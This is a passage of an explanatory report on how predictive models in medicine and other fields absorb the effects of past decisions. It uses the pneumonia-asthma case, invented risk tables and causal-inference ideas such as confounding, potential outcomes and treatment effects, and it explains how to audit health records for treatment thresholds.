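# Spurious shortcuts and confounding in predictive models that guide decisions

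## Why an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful decision

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses a person's recorded characteristics (features) to estimate how likely some outcome is. Its makers fit it to past cases with known outcomes. Hospitals, child-welfare agencies, employers and courts consult these estimates before they act. In the past cases, however, doctors and caseworkers were already acting, often on the same warning signs the model now uses. Where their actions worked, the people they worried about most can look safe in the records. If decision-makers then do less for people with low estimates, they may withdraw the help that made those estimates low.

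### The pneumonia study

The standard example is a mid-1990s project in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to cut hospital costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the plan, which was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit the high-risk patients and send the low-risk ones home. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It had 46 features for each patient, including age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

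One of the methods being tested was a rule learner, a program that searches for readable if-then statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that assigns high risk to anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. One night the program produced a stranger rule, which said that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

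Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked the project's doctors about the pattern. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought it was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and treated them so effectively that they died less often than other patients.

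Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They still found that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, whichever type of model they fitted. The reason is less certain. The 2015 paper states that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, while in the 2017 account the doctors offer this as a likely reason, and neither gives a count. Admission decisions could also have contributed, since the records cover only admitted patients. If hospitals admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia, the admitted asthmatics would be a healthier group to begin with. Either way, the lower odds would reflect what doctors did and would not show what happens to an asthmatic at home.

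The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, programs that have hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights and are hard to interpret. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each feature. On the 14,199 patients, the lead was only about 0.02.

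The team nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky for real patients. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The team could repair that fault, for instance by retraining without the asthmatics, but worried about faults that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt and aggressive care, which would lead a network to recommend sending them home as well. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight and change it. The worry was justified, because when Caruana and colleagues fitted a modern readable model to the same data, with an AUC of 0.857, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project had missed.

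The researchers knew about the general problem. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on these records and stated that any use of them would have to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other, but error rates measured on inpatients could not test this assumption. The cleanest test would be a trial that assigns patients to home or hospital at random, which the researchers ruled out because it would send some very ill people home. Ambrosino and colleagues renamed their model's two outputs from "outpatient therapy" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk", because a model fitted to inpatients can only predict death among inpatients.

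The project's other dataset, which did include people treated at home, shows how much this can matter. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) tested a neural network on 686 of these patients. The network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five (1.3%) died, suffered a severe complication or needed intensive care. Doctors had sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had such outcomes. The paper used the lower admission rate to estimate savings of $1.479 billion a year across American emergency departments. However, its figures imply that 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, including three of the five with bad outcomes. The network would have sent these 132 patients home, and nobody observed how they would have fared there.

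The paper states this assumption and defends it on the grounds that a cut-off near 1% selects only patients at very low risk and that the network took many characteristics into account. It also cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming anyone's health. The trial is evidence that risk predictions can help, but it tested a different model, which advised doctors rather than replacing them.

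### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and simplified, except for the overall death rate of 10.86%, which comes from the real data. Ten thousand people have pneumonia, and doctors either give each patient intensive care or do not.

| Group | Care | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Intensive care | 960 | 48 | 5% |
| Asthma | No intensive care | 40 | 12 | 30% |
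| No asthma | Intensive care | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| No asthma | No intensive care | 8,100 | 972 | 12% |

Of the 1,000 asthmatics, 60 died, a recorded risk of 6%. Of the 9,000 other patients, 1,026 died, a recorded risk of 11.4%. Suppose also that, within each group, the patients who received intensive care were no sicker than those who did not. This is rarely true in real hospitals, but assuming it limits the example to one problem. Any asthmatic would then face a 30% risk of death without intensive care.

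A model whose only feature is asthma will predict a risk of 6% for asthmatics and 11.4% for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. Its AUC is poor, about 0.525, because a single yes-or-no feature can only divide ten thousand people into two groups; the real models used 46 features. Still, the order of the two groups' predicted risks matches the records.

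The model's predictions matched every number in the records. The hospital now starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, without intensive care. All 1,000 asthmatics go home, and 300 of them die, up from 60 before. Care for the other patients doesn't change, so total deaths rise from 1,086 to 1,326.

A different model, which predicts the risk of death without intensive care, gives 30% for asthmatics and 12% for other patients. It would have kept the asthmatics in hospital. But anyone who checked it against the old records would think it was broken, because it predicts 30% for a group in which 6% died, and its AUC is 0.475, which is worse than guessing.

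The gap between the two models comes from the historical policy, the way in which doctors made decisions while the data were accumulating. Here the policy was to give intensive care to 96% of asthmatics and 10% of the others. Statisticians describe what such a policy does to the records with potential outcomes. Each patient has two: Y(1), what happens with the intervention (here intensive care), and Y(0), what happens without it. The records only ever contain one of them. For 960 asthmatics that is Y(1), and for 40 it is Y(0), so the recorded risk is a blend:

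0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%

More generally, write π(x) for the share of patients with features x who received the intervention. If treated and untreated patients with the same features are otherwise alike, then

recorded risk(x) = π(x) × risk with treatment(x) + (1 − π(x)) × risk without treatment(x).

The two risks on the right depend on the disease and the treatment, while the weights depend on how doctors choose treatments. When past decisions partly caused the recorded outcomes, as here, the outcomes have a decision dependency, and a model fitted to them retains the old weights. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) base their case against using ordinary outcome models to choose cancer treatments mainly on this problem. Such a model predicts the chance of an outcome if doctors keep deciding as they always have, but it is introduced to change their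 decisions.

Whether 6% is the right number depends on the target, the exact quantity a model is meant to estimate. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for next year's patients should want the asthma pattern in its model, since asthmatics will go on receiving good care and surviving. The insurer needs the 6% estimate, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs 30%, so they can't use the same model.

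The same problem occurs in QRISK3, a model that doctors in the United Kingdom now use to help decide who should start taking statins. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) explain in *The risks of risk assessment*, the model's developers ignored the statins that people began taking during those ten years. A person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later started treatment. How far this lowers the estimates depends on how many people started statins and how well the drugs worked, so the asthma case does not show how large the effect is here.

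### Seeing an action and setting it

One possible fix is to add treatment to the model as a feature and then predict risk without treatment. In the invented example, this gives the right answer for asthmatics, the 30% risk recorded among those who did not receive intensive care, but only because the example assumes that treated and untreated asthmatics were equally sick.

Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a model that was fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand and includes blood-pressure medication among its features. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 and takes the medication, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the medication feature to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but that is not a reason for her to stop taking it. Most likely, people on medication had a history of high blood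 pressure that the model did not include, and that history both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk of disease.

This is confounding: something influences both the decision and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent effect of the one on the other. The invented example contains it too, as soon as asthma drops out of view. Of the 8,140 patients without intensive care, 984 died, or 12.1%. Of the 1,860 with it, 102 died, or 5.5%. Intensive care seems to lower the risk by 6.6 percentage points. But asthmatics, who fare worst without it, make up only 40 of the 8,140. If nobody at all received intensive care, the risk would be

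0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.8%,

and if everybody did, it would be 5.9%. The true average benefit is 7.9 points.

The figures 12.1% and 13.8% answer different questions. One is the risk among people whom doctors were seen to leave without intensive care. The other is the risk if someone sets intensive care to "no" for the whole population. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a hierarchy on this distinction, which Pearl (2018) summarises in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. It has three levels:

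- Association, or seeing, written P(y | x): how does observing x change the probability of y? The 12.1% belongs here, as does the 6% for asthmatics.
- Intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x)): what happens to y if someone sets x? The 13.8% belongs here.
- Counterfactual, or imagining, written P(y_x | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, what would have followed from x instead?

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl argues that no quantity of passively collected records can by itself answer a question about intervention. Ordinary machine learning, which fits predictions to recorded outcomes, is at the level of association, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places it there. It places programs that try out actions and learn from the results at the level of intervention.

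Under Pearl's claim, records can still answer questions about intervention when somebody supplies the missing causal knowledge. The calculation of 13.8% used only the records and the assumption that asthma was the only thing influencing both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. Pearl shows, for a case of exactly this form, that the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, meaning that the recorded features account for all the confounding.

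Estimating an action's effect from records also requires overlap, which means that every kind of patient sometimes received each action. If all 1,000 asthmatics had gone to intensive care, the table would have no row for asthmatics who didn't, and no method could fill it in from these records alone. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a real-life example in 2024: a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition cannot learn from its own records how those patients would do without it.

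Counterfactual questions require still more information. Of the 960 asthmatics in intensive care, 912 survived, and one such question is how many of those survivors it saved. Without intensive care 288 of the 960 would have died, and with it 48 did, so it saved at least 240. It could have saved as many as 288, if the 48 who died would all have lived without it. Even a perfect randomised trial would not narrow that range, because no patient can be observed both with and without intensive care. A doctor choosing where to treat the next patient needs only an answer at the intervention level.

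*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes the hospital's treatment policy as the confounding factor in the asthma case. In the stricter sense used here, asthma is the confounder because it affects both who gets intensive care and who dies. Treatment lies on the path between asthma and death, and it is part of the reason asthmatics' recorded risk is low. The stricter usage makes it easier to see why sending someone home because of the 6% would be harmful, even though the forecast itself is harmless.

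### Two kinds of spurious correlation

In this report, a correlation is spurious when it holds in the data but does not support the use someone makes of it. This definition covers two quite different cases.

Some spurious correlations come from how the data was recorded. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did very well at first, but its performance collapsed on images from elsewhere because it had been relying on traces of the X-ray machine that took each image. One machine was in an intensive care unit and was used mostly for very ill patients, so the model labelled its images high-risk whatever the lungs looked like. The machine has no effect on whether a patient has pneumonia, so the model was using a shortcut, which means relying on a spurious correlation that produces a good score without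 the ability the score is meant to measure.

Asthmatics in those hospitals did survive more often, and past decisions produced that pattern. Lengerich and colleagues distinguish the underlying risk of a disease from its effective risk, which is the risk that remains after people respond to it. They estimate that in the pneumonia data, a history of chest pain is associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, and chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds. They believe patients with these conditions receive earlier and more aggressive care. If so, a model that predicts lower risk for these patients is correct about their effective risk.

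The difference matters most when checking a model. Testing it at another hospital with different scanners is a good way to expose dependence on a scanner, but will do little to expose the asthma pattern if that hospital also rushes asthmatics to intensive care. Collecting data on new patients over the following year does not help either if doctors treat them as before, because more data only makes the 6% estimate more precise.

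In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana claimed that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen patterns that are statistically true but wrong for the model's purpose. This is an experienced practitioner's impression, not a count, but the pneumonia data give it some support, with at least three such patterns among 46 features.

### When the model changes the data

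Models often run on data that differ from their training data, which is known as distribution shift. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, or a clinic may open in a neighbourhood with older patients. These changes come from outside the model and make its predictions less accurate.

A model that guides decisions can itself change the treatment practice on which its predictions depend. In the invented example, the hospital's rule cut the share of asthmatics receiving intensive care from 96% to zero. That share is the weight π in the blend, so their death rate rose from 6% to 30%, even though asthma was no more dangerous than before and the patients were the same sort of people. If doctors had followed the rule for only half of the asthmatics they would otherwise have put in intensive care, π would have fallen to 0.48 and the death rate would have risen to 18%. Van Geloven and colleagues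 use the term "prediction paradox" for this effect, in which using predictions to guide treatment changes how doctors treat people and so can invalidate predictions based on the old practice.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that the familiar warning about correlation and causation does not quite fit this situation, because it concerns variables already in the records. The model's output was not in the records, since the model did not exist when the patients were treated. Introducing the model changes the treatment policy, and its value depends on how that change affects patients. The model's accuracy under the old policy does not show what that effect will be.

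Predictions can also become inaccurate because acting on them helps patients. Suppose the hospital had instead responded to the 11.4% risk among patients without asthma by giving all 9,000 of them intensive care. Their death rate would have fallen to 6%, and deaths among them from 1,026 to 540. The model would then be badly calibrated for this group, having predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, because the hospital acted on its predictions and saved lives. A mismatch between predictions and outcomes after a model goes into use can therefore accompany either 240 extra deaths or 486 fewer. A good match is not reassuring by itself either, since some predictions stay accurate because acting on them does harm.

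## Choosing which outcome to predict

We have to decide what a model's output should mean before fitting it to the pneumonia records. "Risk of death" is too vague, because an asthmatic's risk under the doctors' usual care differs from their risk without intensive care. Four prediction targets cover most uses. Below, X stands for a person's features, and Y is 1 if the person dies and 0 otherwise. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with features X, which is their risk of death.

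- E[Y | X] is the risk under the historical policy: 6% for asthmatics and, by the same kind of blend, 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.4% for other patients. It suits decisions that leave care as it is, such as an insurer's budget for next year.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the risk without the intervention, or untreated risk: 30% for asthmatics and 12% for others. It suits a decision about whether someone can safely go without.
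- E[Y(a) | X] is the risk under each available action a. With two actions it is a pair of numbers, 5% with intensive care and 30% without for asthmatics, 6% and 12% for others. It suits a choice among treatments, especially when patients differ in how they weigh side effects against survival.
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is the effect of the intervention: 25 percentage points off the risk for asthmatics and 6 points off for others. It suits the allocation of something scarce.

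Suppose the hospital has 1,000 intensive-care places for these 10,000 people. If nobody received intensive care, 1,380 would die. Giving the places to people without asthma, the group with the higher risk under the historical policy, would prevent 60 of those deaths. Giving them to asthmatics, who have a higher untreated risk and benefit more from intensive care, would prevent 250.

Anyone with records of X and Y can estimate E[Y | X]. Estimating the other targets also requires a different kind of data or an assumption, and Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Analysts therefore benefit from knowing when E[Y | X] is sufficient.

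### When a forecast is enough

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that many decisions need no causal inference. For example, one policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, while another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. A study of rain would help both, but only the first needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

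Write V(a, Y) for the payoff from action a when the outcome is Y. Changing the action changes the payoff by

dV/da = ∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂Y × ∂Y/∂a).

The term ∂V/∂a is the value of the action at a given outcome. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The term ∂Y/∂a is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. A rain dance has no payoff apart from any rain it brings, so the decision to perform one depends only on its effect on the weather.

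Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement among patients of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies within the year. Of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to two-thirds of these patients, using 3,305 features from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died in that period. They then simulated giving this group's operations to eligible patients of medium risk who had not had one. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived to benefit, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

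Two precautions keep this close to an umbrella problem. The researchers left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The simulation still has a weakness, because it applies a model trained on patients who had surgery to people who did not. If surgeons had turned some of those people away for frailty that insurance claims do not record, more of them would die than the model predicts.

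A plain forecast is enough when the action doesn't change the predicted outcome, other decisions that affect the outcome will continue as before, and people differ in what they gain from the action mainly because they differ in that outcome. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) otherwise argue for causal prediction in *Treatment Drop-in*, but they accept that such cases exist in medicine. In palliative care, for example, a family may want to know what to expect without planning to change it.

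Some other examples in *Prediction Policy Problems* fit these conditions poorly. A judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial needs to know how likely the person is to commit a crime if released. That is an untreated risk, and the records show the untreated outcome only for people whom judges released. Another example is identifying the young people at highest risk in order to help them, where the purpose of acting is to change the outcome.

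### When the action is meant to change the outcome

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. A doctor might conclude that such a patient will not live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy and withhold it. But fast-growing tumours are more sensitive to radiation, so the doctor would withhold radiotherapy from the patients it helps most. The doctor needed E[Y(a) | X], the patient's expected survival with and without radiotherapy. The model could still satisfy every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models, because the checklist allows developers to ignore treatment.

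Developers who do want to predict the untreated risk can easily fail to do so. Sperrin and colleagues discuss treatment drop-in, which occurs when people in the development data begin treatment after the time of prediction but before the outcome. The statins that people started during QRISK3's ten-year follow-up are an example. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, explain why the obvious fixes are inadequate. Excluding people who already take the drug at the start, or adding treatment at the start as a feature, does not account for those who begin later. Developers can end a person's follow-up when treatment begins, but this assumes that starting treatment is unrelated to risk, and doctors tend to prescribe to people whose risk worries them.

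Suppose a group has an 11% ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke without statins, but half of them start statins soon after the prediction, which cuts their risk by a quarter, to 8.25%. If those who start statins are otherwise like the rest, the group's recorded risk will be about 9.6%. According to Lin and colleagues, British guidelines told doctors to consider statins for anyone whose QRISK estimate was above 10%. A model fitted to these records would place the whole group below that threshold, partly because so many of them had taken statins.

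Users also ask such models questions that their developers never meant them to answer. Sperrin and colleagues have heard of people entering a lower body mass index into QRISK to see what losing weight would do for a patient, and suspect that the practice is widespread. Answering that question requires E[Y(a) | X] with weight loss as the action. Changing an input cannot estimate this, just as it could not for blood-pressure medication in the New Zealand model. Because doctors and patients need answers to these questions, Sperrin and colleagues doubt that telling users to stop will work, and would rather developers build models that can answer them. The section on estimating risk under a stated action describes methods for doing so.

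### High risk is not high benefit

Even a correct estimate of untreated risk can be the wrong guide to who should get help. In the pneumonia example, asthmatics have both the highest untreated risk and the most to gain from intensive care. If the example also included a few patients dying of cancer, with a 70% risk of death without intensive care and 68% with it, they would have the highest untreated risk, but intensive care would lower it by only 2 percentage points.

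Ranking people by risk and ranking them by how much an intervention would help them give the same order when the intervention cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that removes a quarter of the risk lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 point, so treating the people at highest risk first also prevents the most harm. Whether a given intervention works this way has to be tested, and some of the clearest evidence that it may not comes from companies trying to keep their customers.

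Companies trying to retain customers usually predict who is about to leave and send those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested that practice with two randomised field experiments, both described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award*. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to a renewal message, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Because the offers were assigned at random, Ascarza could estimate how their effect varied with a customer's history, using random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. She used the experimental data to simulate different targeting rules, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*. In these simulations, choosing customers by estimated response instead of risk of leaving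 lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some instances, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased departures.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found the same problem in a public service. In 2017 the City University of New York randomly chose half of 25,167 community-college students to receive extra texts and emails about renewing their financial-aid applications. The reminders raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points, from about 36.5%. The researchers then estimated the results of reminding only half of the students. Reminding the half least likely to file would have brought the share to about 38.5%, worse than choosing at random. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have brought it to 41.2%.

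Confounding cannot explain the poor result. The researchers learned which students were unlikely to file from a control group randomly assigned to get no extra reminders, so the model predicted Y(0), as intended. But those predictions were the wrong basis for choosing whom to remind, because a reminder probably helps students who are close to filing the most and does little for those who are far from it.

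A simple model captures part of this. Suppose a reminder doubles every student's odds of filing. A student with a 5% chance of filing rises to 9.5%, one with a 50% chance to 67%, and one with a 95% chance to 97%, so students in the middle gain the most. Athey and colleagues fitted a model of this form, estimating the increase in odds from the data. When they used it to target half of the students, they obtained about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 68% for a more flexible method that estimated the effects directly.

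In another retention experiment, messages did more harm than good among customers with the lowest predicted chance of staying and almost nothing for those with a high chance. *Segment Discovery* (2024) and *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) probably report the same experiment, since both describe a company that messaged customers with retention scores below 0.391. A rule based on estimated effects selected 6.47% of customers, yet produced a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than the company's rule. The customers it left out may have found the messages intrusive.

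High-risk people sometimes respond to an intervention. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company randomly chose which of its likely leavers to call, and the calls reduced their chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether customers at lower risk would have responded more.

### Do good decisions need accurate effects?

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) argues that even when a decision depends on an effect, making it well doesn't require an accurate estimate of that effect. Suppose a firm wants to send an offer to anyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. If the true effect on a customer is 3 points, a model that estimates 9 correctly leads the firm to send the offer, while a model that estimates 0 is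 closer to the truth but leads the firm to withhold it.

For this reason, they argue, confounded records can be more useful than a clean experiment. Experiments are expensive and therefore often small, and estimates from a small sample vary so much that many fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. A large set of ordinary records gives stable estimates, but with a bias that more data doesn't remove. If the bias doesn't push an estimate across the threshold, more data makes the right decision more certain even though the estimated effect stays wrong, but otherwise it makes the wrong decision more certain.

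They go further and suggest that a model of the outcome alone may do as well as a model of the effect. They tested this on data from 13,979,592 people, whom the advertising company Criteo had randomly assigned to be shown adverts or not. One decision tree estimated the advert's effect on each person. Another, trained only on the 15% who had not seen the advert, predicted who would buy something or respond in a similar way without it. At any given cost, targeting with the outcome model produced at least as much benefit as targeting with the effect model.

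This can happen when effects are small and hard to estimate, outcomes are easier to predict, and the two are correlated, as they are if adverts work best on people who were already inclined to buy. Reminders to file for financial aid offer some support. Targeting the students *most* likely to file worked well, and for large groups it beat targeting by flexible estimates of the effect. But the usual practice is to help those at greatest risk, and it took an experiment to find out which students to target. An outcome model can stand in for an effect model once there is evidence of how outcomes and effects are related.

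In the pneumonia example, the patients who gain most from intensive care have the lower recorded risk. The better a past policy targeted the people it could help, the lower those people can fall in a ranking based on recorded outcomes. Many medical policies are designed to target such people, so evidence from advertising is weak support for using plain outcome models in medicine.

The two camps partly agree. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that an ordinary outcome model may suffice if developers can cheaply run a trial that gives randomly chosen groups of clinicians access to the model before wider use. Fernández-Loría and Provost advise caution about targeting by predicted outcomes, and their Criteo comparison relied on an experiment. They differ most over what to do when no experiment is available. An advertiser can then reasonably risk using a biased ranking, since a mistake usually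 wastes an advert, but a hospital that takes the same risk may send home people who needed care.

### When the recorded outcome stands in for another

All four targets are defined for a given outcome Y, but the recorded outcome is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a well-known case in which health-care cost was the proxy for health need. A person who is ill but rarely gets care has low costs, so a model can predict cost perfectly and still miss that person's need.

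When a model predicts a proxy, the records measure the wrong thing. This differs from decision dependency, where the records may measure the right thing, such as death, but under care that the new decision would change. Randomising an intervention would stop outcomes from depending on who used to receive it, but cost would still be a poor measure of need. The two faults can occur together, since cost is partly a record of whom doctors decided to treat.

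Proxies are sometimes useful. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite research in which visits to a brand's website, which are far more common than purchases, predicted remarkably well who would buy. They also warn that the people whose purchases a promotion increases most are not necessarily the ones who bring in the most profit. A proxy is safe for choosing people if it ranks them roughly as the real outcome would, and checking that requires some data on the real outcome.

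### Writing the target down

Most of these mistakes are easier to catch if the developers write five things down before they open the data.

1. Population: everyone who will face the decision. For pneumonia, that includes people whom doctors used to treat at home, who are missing from inpatient records.
2. Prediction time: the moment of the decision, which limits the features to what is known by then. In the financial-aid study, dropping out of college strongly predicted a weaker response to reminders, but that information became available only during the semester.
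3. Action: what someone will do, for how long, and what happens to other care. Starting a statin today is a different action from taking one for ten years. "Untreated" needs defining too, because, as Sperrin and colleagues note, a doctor who prescribes a statin may also recommend exercise, a better diet and giving up smoking.
4. Outcome: the event, how the records capture it, and what it stands in for, if anything.
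5. Horizon: when counting starts and stops. Kleinberg and colleagues counted deaths from one to twelve months after surgery, partly because studies had found substantial disability at six months and better results at twelve.

A doctor deciding whether to admit someone might predict the risk that an adult who arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia will die within 30 days of arrival if the doctor sends them home today with antibiotics and they can return if they get worse. An insurer could keep the same population, outcome and 30-day period, but would predict the risk if doctors treat these patients as they do now.

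## Finding traces of past decisions in the data

Suppose the developers of a pneumonia model want it to predict the risk of death within 30 days if the doctor sends the patient home. They have to find out how far the records depart from this target. The outcome column alone won't help, because it has the same 0 for a patient who was never in danger and for one whom intensive care saved. The developers therefore audit the records before training to find the decisions behind those entries. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide for builders of hospital models, explains that such work matters in general because a model is only as trustworthy as its data, and the steps before modelling largely determine the quality of that data.

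### How to audit a dataset

The audit begins with a timeline for a single patient. It marks the moment of prediction, the earlier period that supplies the features, and the later period in which the outcome may occur. For pneumonia, the prediction is made when doctors decide whether to admit the patient, so a blood test from the second day in hospital can't be a feature.

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, used public intensive-care data to show that the choice of that moment can greatly change both a model's performance and its usefulness to doctors. One tempting mistake is to count backwards from the outcome, for instance by collecting each patient's vital signs from six hours before death. Doctors don't know which patients are six hours from death, so they could not use the model under the conditions in which it was tested.

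The developers then list every action that anyone took along the timeline, such as tests, drugs, transfers and discharges. They include actions that have no column in the data. The pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues contain no treatments, so this part of the list would have to come from people who worked in those hospitals. Longer follow-up adds more actions to the list. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand, treated a standard model's output as the risk without intervention. Its authors acknowledge that this is inaccurate because some patients start treatment during follow-up.

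The developers can draw the list as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If X stands for the recorded features, A for intensive care and Y for death, the pneumonia graph has the arrows X → A, X → Y and A → Y. The developers should also add U, for anything that influenced the doctors but wasn't recorded, such as how ill the patient looked. If U also affects survival, it has arrows to both A and Y and is an unrecorded confounder. The developers need to know how the hospital worked to choose the arrows, because the data alone are rarely enough.

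Finally, the developers tabulate how often people with each feature received each action. In the invented pneumonia example, 96% of asthmatics received intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients. A gap that large, combined with a recorded risk lower than doctors would expect, is a good reason to investigate a feature. The developers divide measurements such as blood pressure into narrow bands, because treatment may start at a cut-off. A rate of 0% or 100% means there is no overlap for that group.

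The table cannot prove that treatment lowered the risk, and nobody can make it without treatment columns. Caruana and colleagues could therefore only suspect that treatment explained the low risks for chest pain and chronic lung disease, and they proposed further investigation before anyone removed or edited those terms. Some odd patterns are noise. Their model showed risk falling after the age of 100, which they attributed to the small number of patients that old. For a jump at about 86, they suggested fitting the model to another sample to see whether it persisted.

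Past decisions get into data in five main ways, and each has its own graph.

### Treatment changes the outcome

*X → A → Y, and X → Y*

This is the same pattern as in the asthma example. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes the same problem in severity scores trained on later events such as septic shock, and credits the point to a 2013 paper by Paxton and colleagues on models built from medical records.

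The pattern can also appear within a single measurement. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so higher levels should mean greater danger. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors in recent intensive-care records from one hospital, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death rose with creatinine up to 3.5 mg/dL and then fell.

As a simplified example, suppose the risk of death without treatment is 10% at a creatinine level of 2, 20% at 3 and 30% at 4. If doctors treat every patient at 3.5 or above, and the treatment halves the risk, the recorded risks will be 10%, 20% and 15%. A model fitted to these records will predict a lower risk at 4 than at 3.

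Three facts support this reading of the real curve. The peak falls at a round number that two common severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, use as a threshold. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys, rises where the risk falls. The drop in risk has also become steeper over three decades of records from the same hospital, as expected if treatment improved. However, this evidence does not come from a trial, and some patients with very high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years, in which case a high reading is normal for them and does not signal a new crisis.

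Sodium has a similar curve. Risk starts to fall at 150 mEq/L, where doctors give more water and electrolytes, and patients above 155 had a lower adjusted risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In simulations, Lengerich and colleagues found that a strictly observed threshold can produce a sudden drop in recorded risk, while a loosely observed one produces a hump. Their program searches for both shapes by checking, for each feature, whether a jump fits the data better than a straight line and where the curve changes direction. Developers can run such a search even when the data contain no treatment records, but the results only show where to investigate.

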